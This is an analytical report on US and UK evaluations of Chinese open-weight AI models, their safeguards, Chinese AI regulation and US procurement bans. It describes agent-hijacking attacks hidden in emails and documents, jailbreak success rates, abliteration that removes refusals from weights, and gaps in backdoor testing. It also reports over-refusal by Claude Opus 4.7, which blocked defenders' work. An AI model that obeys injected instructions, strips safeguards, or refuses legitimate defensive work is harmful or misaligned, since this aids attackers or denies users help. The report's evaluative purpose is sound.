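DeepSeek's own, more favorable results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. The two evaluations differed mainly in their choice of benchmarks. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI said it had committed to its overall set in advance, which counters the suspicion that it chose tests on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model properly.

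The new evaluation reversed a headline finding about cost from September 2025. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI's decision to publish this result counts against the idea that it reports only what makes Chinese models look bad.

### GLM-5.2: a mixed result

CAISI examined safeguards again in July 2026, this time in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judges that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rates GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyberattacks.

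The cyber rating is based partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%.

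Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a benchmark that Z.ai could not have trained on.

None of the attacks in CAISI's hijacking test succeeded against GLM-5.2, a very different result from DeepSeek's. CAISI had each model work as an agent with invented emails, calendars and documents, and hid attacks in them. It combined four harmful goals with three hiding places. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model, then used the most effective one in the real test.

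CAISI also ran a program that repeatedly generates new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is less certain than the result with public attacks because the program tried only one harmful goal and one hiding place, with five runs per model.

The refusal tests were less clear-cut. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that required a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. Because the sample was so small, the true refusal rate on such tasks could still be as high as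 26% at the 95% confidence level, and all ten tasks involved the same piece of software.

Refusing such a task also hinders network defenders, who build attacks to test the networks they protect. If a model refuses only openly malicious requests, CAISI's test can't show whether its developer chose to serve defenders or just did less work on refusals.

In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It is therefore still unclear whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

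CAISI calls all these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts. Anyone with the weights can also use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

A week after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 findings, it and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3, which they had tested before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the agencies could run.

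Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI, testing on its own, had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. Kimi K3 did not reach the most dangerous stage, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

The agencies also told Kimi K3 to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for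 setting off alarms.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten, so their lead looks real, but there were too few attempts to measure its size reliably. The agencies also stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This limit can understate the ability of a model that needs more tokens to succeed.

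Kimi K3's trained refusals did not stop it from attempting any of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence.

Z.ai soon overtook both models with GLM-5.3, which it launched on 14 August 2026. In Z.ai's own run of ExploitBench, the model scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to a news report by 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and ranked the model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

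That date and ranking come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, who also ran their own tests. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude as a competing product, and it compared Claude with all its protections to a model whose weights anyone can download.

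### The missing results on backdoors

CAISI has had a duty to look for backdoors since June 2025. The table lists what it reported testing in the five evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026.

| Models and date of report | Ability | Agent hijacking | Refusals | Political slant | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No result reported |
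| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No result reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No result reported |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No result reported |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Cyber only | No | Cyber only | No | No result reported |

CAISI may have searched for backdoors without publishing what it found, since its mandate includes working with the intelligence agencies. It may also lack a good method. It had the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could have tried a scanner such as Microsoft's. But the GLM-5 models have more than fifty times as many weights as the largest models Microsoft tested it on. Ordinary benchmarks will almost certainly miss a well-chosen trigger.

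The published tests would also have missed the weakness that CrowdStrike reported in the code DeepSeek writes. None of the benchmarks that CAISI describes for GLM-5.2 changes the stated identity of the customer to see whether the code gets worse. Such a test would be fairly easy to add and directly relevant to the duty to look for covert behaviour.

An official who cites these evaluations as clearing a Chinese model, or the hijacking figures as a sign of hidden Chinese control, is assuming a result that CAISI has not reported. Hijacking exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore, and those instructions can come from anyone.

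### Bare weights against finished products

When CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, it compared the model with American models, Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and GPT-5.5, that had both trained refusals, which CAISI calls model-level safeguards, and filters added by the host, which it calls system-level safeguards. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 with trained refusals alone.

CAISI says it set up each model as users would encounter it, with the American models as sold to the public and the Chinese models as they would be if someone ran the weights. That is the right comparison for a government worried about what criminals can do with a downloaded model. It does not establish that American developers train their models to refuse better, because the filters may account for part or all of the difference. CAISI could have checked this by sending the same malicious requests to the versions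 of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that it used to measure ability, which had the filters switched off.

CAISI also did not test a Chinese model with its developer's filters. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services, and it warned that testing those services might give different results, especially for safeguards. This omission matters more for GLM-5.3 because Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Baptista and Chen. Critics told them that such measures are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model.

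American open-weight models would make the best control, but CAISI has made little use of them. It included gpt-oss in the DeepSeek evaluation, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models' safeguards. In the report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the Chinese model beat gpt-oss on seven of eight ability benchmarks, but the only American model in the political comparison is GPT-5. CAISI names no American open-weight model in its GLM-5.2 tests of hijacking and refusals, so its finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other open-weight models is a comparison with Chinese models only.

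As a result, the July report cannot separate the effect of a model being Chinese from the effect of it being open-weight. UK AISI attributes much of the danger to open weights, because developers cannot withdraw them after release. This applies to the American gpt-oss as much as to the Chinese GLM-5.2.

### Whose idea of a safeguard?

CAISI's mandate directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and its refusal tests cover the same risks. CAISI counts it in a model's favor if it refuses to help with an attack, but against it if it refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, though a Chinese official might consider both refusals safeguards. CAISI has good reason to test for the harms that worry its own government, but when it finds that a model has weak safeguards, it means weak against those harms.

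The tests also directly examine only one of the five kinds of safeguard, the refusals trained into a model. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI notes three times that Z.ai "did not self-report" results, on cyber ability, hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests without publishing the results, so a reader who concludes that it ran none is making the worst-case assumption. In August 2026, about a month after CAISI's assessment, Z.ai published two cyber scores for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model.

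### What officials and others made of the results

When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said it "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself found that shortcomings in DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick's statement covers every foreign developer, including those in allied countries such as Canada, but CAISI had tested only three models, all from DeepSeek.

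A narrower reaction, quoted by Axios, still went too far in saying that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned" about Chinese models, including that they are easier to subvert. That was true of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but ten months later CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on a model from a different company, based in Beijing, and none worked.

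## Do Chinese developers and Chinese law apply the same safeguards as American ones?

CAISI can measure the refusal behavior trained into a Chinese model's weights, but it cannot learn from the weights what Chinese law required of the developer or what the developer tested before release. Laws, company documents and release decisions provide some of that information. Whether Chinese safeguards match American ones depends on the kind of safeguard.

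| Safeguard | Chinese practice compared with American | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Weaker on cyberattacks and biology, stricter on Chinese politics | Developers train for different harms. Anyone can remove the refusals from open weights of either country. |
| Testing before release | Unknown for dangerous abilities | Chinese developers publish less, and the state's own tests concentrate on content. |
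| Limits on access | Weaker | Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, and leading American ones do not. |
| Legal duties | Different | China checks public chatbots before launch, mainly for content. American rules mostly require disclosure about severe risks. |
| Rules of military use | Unknown | Armed forces keep many of these rules secret. |

### What Chinese law requires

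The central Chinese regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued it with six other government bodies, and it took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans output that incites subversion or separatism or damages the country's image, along with terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

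Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. That includes nearly every chatbot open to the public, so in practice a company needs clearance before launch. The company tests its model first, and then officials question it. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that many of the officials' questions were about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping.

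*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the company has to show. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, personal rights and unreliable answers in specialised services. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. It also needs a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. Another list of 500 contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Some of these are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training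 its model to avoid the subject of China.

These pass marks suit ordinary use better than determined misuse. A model that barely meets the 95% requirement answers one forbidden question in twenty. If the failures were independent, someone who asked twenty different forbidden questions would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answer. The document sets no pass mark for jailbreaks.

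Cyberattacks and biological weapons are not among the 31 risks. The 2024 text mentions them in one sentence, which advises providers to pay attention to models that might write malware, help make biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy themselves, but sets no test or threshold.

Chinese cybersecurity and standards bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Its list of risks includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, AI that escapes human control, and criminals who retrain open-weight models for their own purposes. American developers worry about most of the same things. But the Framework is guidance, without penalties or pass marks, so it is evidence of Chinese officials' concerns, not of what companies do.

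None of China's binding rules apply to a model used abroad. Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public inside China and exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public, so the regulation does not cover a copy of GLM-5.2 on a server in Ohio. Unless the developer makes a separate version for export, the weights still reflect the training it did to pass the Chinese test, but they do not include the filters and identity checks on its Chinese website. This may be why foreign users of Chinese weights encounter the political refusals but few of the other protections.

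American rules start from a different concern. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they govern and reduce severe risks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that, on weapons and cyber misuse, governments have so far mostly enforced transparency instead of prescribing technical measures. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. It does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chinese authorities examine chatbots before launch, but an American official would be mistaken to infer that the examination must cover bioweapons.

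### What developers publish about their testing

Many leading developers publish a safety policy that names in advance the dangerous abilities that would trigger stronger protection. Nearly all the published policies set such triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that promised to publish a policy by February 2025 when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without one, according to The Next Web, and did not answer questions from TechCrunch.

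DeepSeek has disclosed more. In its 2025 *Nature* article on R1, the company rated the bare model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated it higher once DeepSeek added its own system for screening risky conversations. Foreign buyers who download R1 get the bare model, without that system. The company also warned that users could jailbreak the model or train its protections away.

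Researchers in China know how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and deception by the model. The laboratory followed a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sets a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. The laboratory found no model that had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

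That report is good evidence against the belief that Chinese AI researchers ignore catastrophic risks, but it shows little about Z.ai or Moonshot, which are separate companies that make their own release decisions. They may run similar tests privately. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks, to estimate what a hostile user could do with the weights. A foreign assessor would learn more from a test of that kind on GLM-5.3 than from seeing the model refuse harmful requests.

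### What the models refuse

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability.

SaferAI's result looks worse for Z.ai than that of CAISI (2026), whose tests found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. But GLM-5.2 also attempted all ten of CAISI's exploit tasks that stated no purpose. The findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like most benchmark tasks, did not mention a criminal motive. In that case, GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when users state a malicious purpose, while Opus 4.7 refuses many tasks even when they don't.

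A criminal can get help from GLM-5.2 by not stating the purpose, while a defender may get no help from a stricter model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most open-weight models, was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models. Guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is not persuaded by such cases. He told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware crew, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

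Anthropic's results also do not represent all American developers. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google host these models themselves, so they can block a jailbreak once someone reports it. Z.ai can do that on its own service but not on copies run by others.

*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 with two Chinese open-weight models and Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia. Opus 4.8 did better than all three, both on fixed tests and against an automated attacker that adapted its approach. The testing company Superagent ran the comparison, and the cloud company Ubicloud paid for and published it. Three open-weight models are a small sample, but the American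 one also fell short of Opus 4.8, so being Chinese cannot be the whole explanation for the gap.

Trained refusals offer little protection against someone who has the model's weights, whether the model is Chinese or American. Removing the refusals takes little money or expertise, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced open-weight models.

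### Does distillation strip out safeguards?

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. Some say the copies lose the originals' protections, which could leave Chinese models with weaker refusals.

The most detailed accusation comes from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory by America's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly reached the models through a grey market of proxies, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when an American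 company blocked them. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

The advisory is more specific than most accusations of this kind because it lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but some details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after the stated period and long after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for free under a licence that permits nearly any use. These slips are a reason to want the underlying records, though they do not refute the accusation.

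In material published with the *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which may contain text generated by other companies' models. Their statement predates the advisory and covers only one of the models at issue. Graphistry, a software company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but its silence is little evidence either way.

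In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, or training their own models on its answers. It argued that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This follows partly from how distillation works. A host's filters and account checks run outside the model, so distillation cannot copy them. Trained refusals can carry over, but only to the extent that the training examples contain them, and a developer who collects solutions to programming problems will collect few refusals. Further training on harmless material can also erode a model's existing refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023).

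But the developer can still train refusals in afterwards, or even distill them from another model. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add a safeguard, though one meant for political censorship.

The test results suggest that a model's safeguards depend heavily on what its developer does after distillation. The agencies accuse both DeepSeek and Z.ai of distillation, yet DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of CAISI's malicious requests when testers added a common jailbreak, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber requests it was given under jailbreaks. The two sets of requests were different, so the comparison is rough. A proper experiment would train the same base model with and without the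 distilled answers and compare refusals. Anthropic's February statement included no such comparison. The claim that distillation strips out safeguards is plausible when the developer does nothing further, but unproven as an explanation for how the Chinese models now in use behave.

The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. This could create a new problem of trust, because a wrongly suspected customer would also receive altered answers, with no sign that anything had changed.

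### The GLM-5.3 delay and what followed

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer limiting access to a model for safety reasons. At the launch in August 2026, the company held back the weights for about two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, and said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

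Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had spent two extra weeks on comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence contains one unusual restriction, described in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Before selling access to the model as a service, a company whose group has more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a security review, and Z.ai decides the review's scope and method. This affects large cloud providers, which probably have the best security of anyone likely to host the model. Smaller hosts need no review, and criminals are unlikely to follow the licence.

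Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved, but later tests offer some evidence. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in at least 64% of attempts. Anthropic is a competitor, but a rate that high still makes it hard to believe that the extra work produced strong refusals. They also found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, so the dangerous abilities were still in the public weights. Z.ai had promised to reserve the most sensitive abilities for verified users, but it could have done so only on its own service. Axios reported that Z.ai conceded at the launch that it would be unable to control how people used or modified the weights.

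The two-week delay may have helped defenders more. Z.ai says its GLM models have found over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is little time to fix flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days before they publish one.

For most people, the model's size limits access more than its licence does. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights. The full version needs 1,508 gigabytes of memory, and the compressed versions Cornelißen lists need between 217 and 801. A Mac costing a little over €10,000 could barely load a medium-sized compressed version. That price excludes most amateurs, but not a state or a successful ransomware gang. Cornelißen adds that an attacker with such a machine could already afford a subscription to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier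 less than the headlines suggest. However, the attacker does gain a model that no provider can switch off.

Anthropic's restrictions on comparable abilities have lasted longer. It offers Mythos, a version of its Claude Fable 5 model without the cyber safeguards, only to vetted organisations, and it has not published the weights. Z.ai cited the same danger as Anthropic and borrowed some of its methods, but then released the model, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Its conduct contradicts two assumptions an observer could have made before August, that Chinese laboratories did not care about cyber misuse and that they would restrict a dangerous model as Anthropic had.

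### Will Beijing keep allowing open weights?

In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that Chinese officials did not see the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped it. He does not think they have settled the matter, though. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness", which many foreign observers took as an endorsement of open weights whatever the danger. Webster points out that Xi's next point called for security and controllability, and that the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before the current language models existed.

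Webster doubts the common foreign prediction that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents. Chinese internet users must pass several identity checks before they can reach a large audience, the models have some political restrictions built into their weights, and running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

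Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy, suggested in July that as open-weight models approach the abilities of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (quoted in Shen 2026, South China Morning Post). Had he said "will", the argument would be mirror-imaging, because Beijing gains things from open weights that Washington does not. Open weights put Chinese technology into products around the world, undercut expensive American rivals, and let companies short of chips reach users they could not serve themselves. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 seven weeks after Shen's article appeared.

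If Beijing withheld future models' weights, foreign attackers would lose a source of models they can alter. Foreign governments and companies could also no longer run the newest Chinese models on their own computers. Anyone who wanted to use those models would have to use hosted versions and send their data to the developer. Copies of GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation.

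## What do American procurement bans assume about foreign models?

An agency can avoid judging a Chinese developer's safeguards by not buying its models. So far Washington has restricted those models mainly through its own purchasing, but it has considered broader measures. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The list names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security.

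Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach even though Z.ai was already on the list, under the name Zhipu. Axios' source had believed that a listing would effectively cut off American access. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration was still negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models, separately from its voluntary testing framework.

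### The first bans

The first American bans came within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, and most covered DeepSeek's own app and service. On 31 January, NASA's chief AI officer told staff not to use DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks (Inside Government Contracts, *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). The House of Representatives stopped its staff from installing DeepSeek on official phones and computers, citing criminals rather than the company itself: "threat actors" were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software.

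Texas, New York and Virginia had acted against DeepSeek by 11 February. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas spoke of "data-harvesting AI" and Chinese espionage, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York banned the DeepSeek application from state devices and networks, citing surveillance and censorship by a foreign government. Virginia barred state employees and contract staff from downloading or using the application.

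These bans assume that what an official types into a service run from China may reach the Chinese state. This assumption requires little speculation about DeepSeek's motives, because the company stores users' data in China, where the authorities can demand it. In most of these cases, the scope of the ban also matches the reason for it, because banning the app stops the flow of data that the officials were worried about.

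### How an exclusion and removal order is made

An exclusion and removal order is broader, barring a supplier from federal purchases and removing its products from federal systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 provided for these orders and set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The council's members come from the main purchasing, security and intelligence bodies and from the Commerce Department, including NIST, CAISI's parent.

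Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the procedure starts with a referral, in which anyone inside or outside the government can tell the council that a supplier or product may endanger national security. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend an order. The supplier has 30 days after receiving notice to argue against the recommendation.

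The secretary of homeland security can then turn the recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier that objects has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The council's task is to reduce supply-chain risk, which *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* summarises as the risk of "surveillance, denial, disruption, or manipulation" of technology or the information in it. Under the Act, the council judges that risk, but nobody is required to test the product.

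The director of national intelligence issued the first order in 2025 against Acronis, a cybersecurity company from Switzerland, a friendly country. The order excluded Acronis from intelligence contracts and the most sensitive information systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), it has no end date. It took effect on 11 July and appeared on the government's contracting website on 18 September.

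An order also binds companies that work for the government. *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza, explains that contractors may not supply a prohibited product or use one in performing the contract, and must check the contracting website for new orders during the contract. The council's rules, as eCFR reproduces them, impose no duty on other private organisations, so a hotel chain can keep a product that a federal contractor has to remove.

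It is unclear what counts as "use". After the Acronis order, National Law Review wrote that contractors were "left to speculate" about it until regulators gave an answer. The uncertainty is greater for a language model than for backup software. For example, a contractor's programmer might accept three lines of code from an assistant built on a Chinese model, though the assistant itself would never be part of what the government receives.

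### What the DeepSeek order gives as its reasons

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek on 24 July 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published it on 20 October. The order, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length, requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates. Agencies must also remove those companies' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not cover national security systems or systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.

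Nearly all of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The table applies each one to an American company that downloads the weights and runs them in the United States.

| Reason DHS gives | DeepSeek's app or hosted service | DeepSeek weights run by an American company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | Applies | Does not apply |
| Chinese law lets cyber and intelligence bodies enter companies' infrastructure | Applies | Does not expose the user's data. The state could still have influenced training. |
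| Opening an account hands over personal information and may allow tracking | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Applies only if the surrounding software sends data there |
| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | Applies to the app | Does not apply |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Applies | Applies |

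Only the last reason carries over in full, and DHS gives it one sentence. It applies to any model, because nobody can yet rule out a hidden flaw by reading the weights, even in an American model. To single out DeepSeek, DHS must also assume that the Chinese state would want to plant a flaw and could make the company do it. The passage on Chinese law supports the second assumption, but it describes access to infrastructure such as a company's servers, which is different from the power to direct how the company trains a model.

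The order's temporary measures also reflect DHS's focus on data. Until they finish removing DeepSeek products, agencies "are encouraged" to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity. These are sensible ways to catch a leak, but they would not reveal that a model wrote weak code or slanted a summary.

DHS may have better evidence than it published, because it acted on the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence", some of which may be secret. The published sources that Bot Mutiny lists are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. China's foreign ministry responded by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". Bot Mutiny found no response from DeepSeek in the notice or in the news report it drew on.

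### Does the order cover a locally run derivative?

An agency that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights to its own server is almost certainly covered, because the weights are a DeepSeek product. Products that other companies have made from those weights are harder cases.

Suppose an American company trains R1 further on tax documents and sells the result to an agency, which runs it offline. On a natural reading, the agency must remove it because it is a third-party product "developed using" a DeepSeek implementation. "Implementation" could also be read more narrowly as a working installation of DeepSeek's service, so that the order covers only products that send requests to it. But DHS links the collection of account data specifically to copies that DeepSeek hosts, so its drafters evidently knew that others host copies too, and Bot Mutiny reports no exemption for those copies.

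The wording becomes harder to apply as the connection to DeepSeek weakens. If an American company distilled R1 into Meta's Llama, as DeepSeek itself did, the resulting model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but the company would have used DeepSeek to develop it. Taken literally, the wording could even cover accounting software whose programmers used DeepSeek as a coding assistant.

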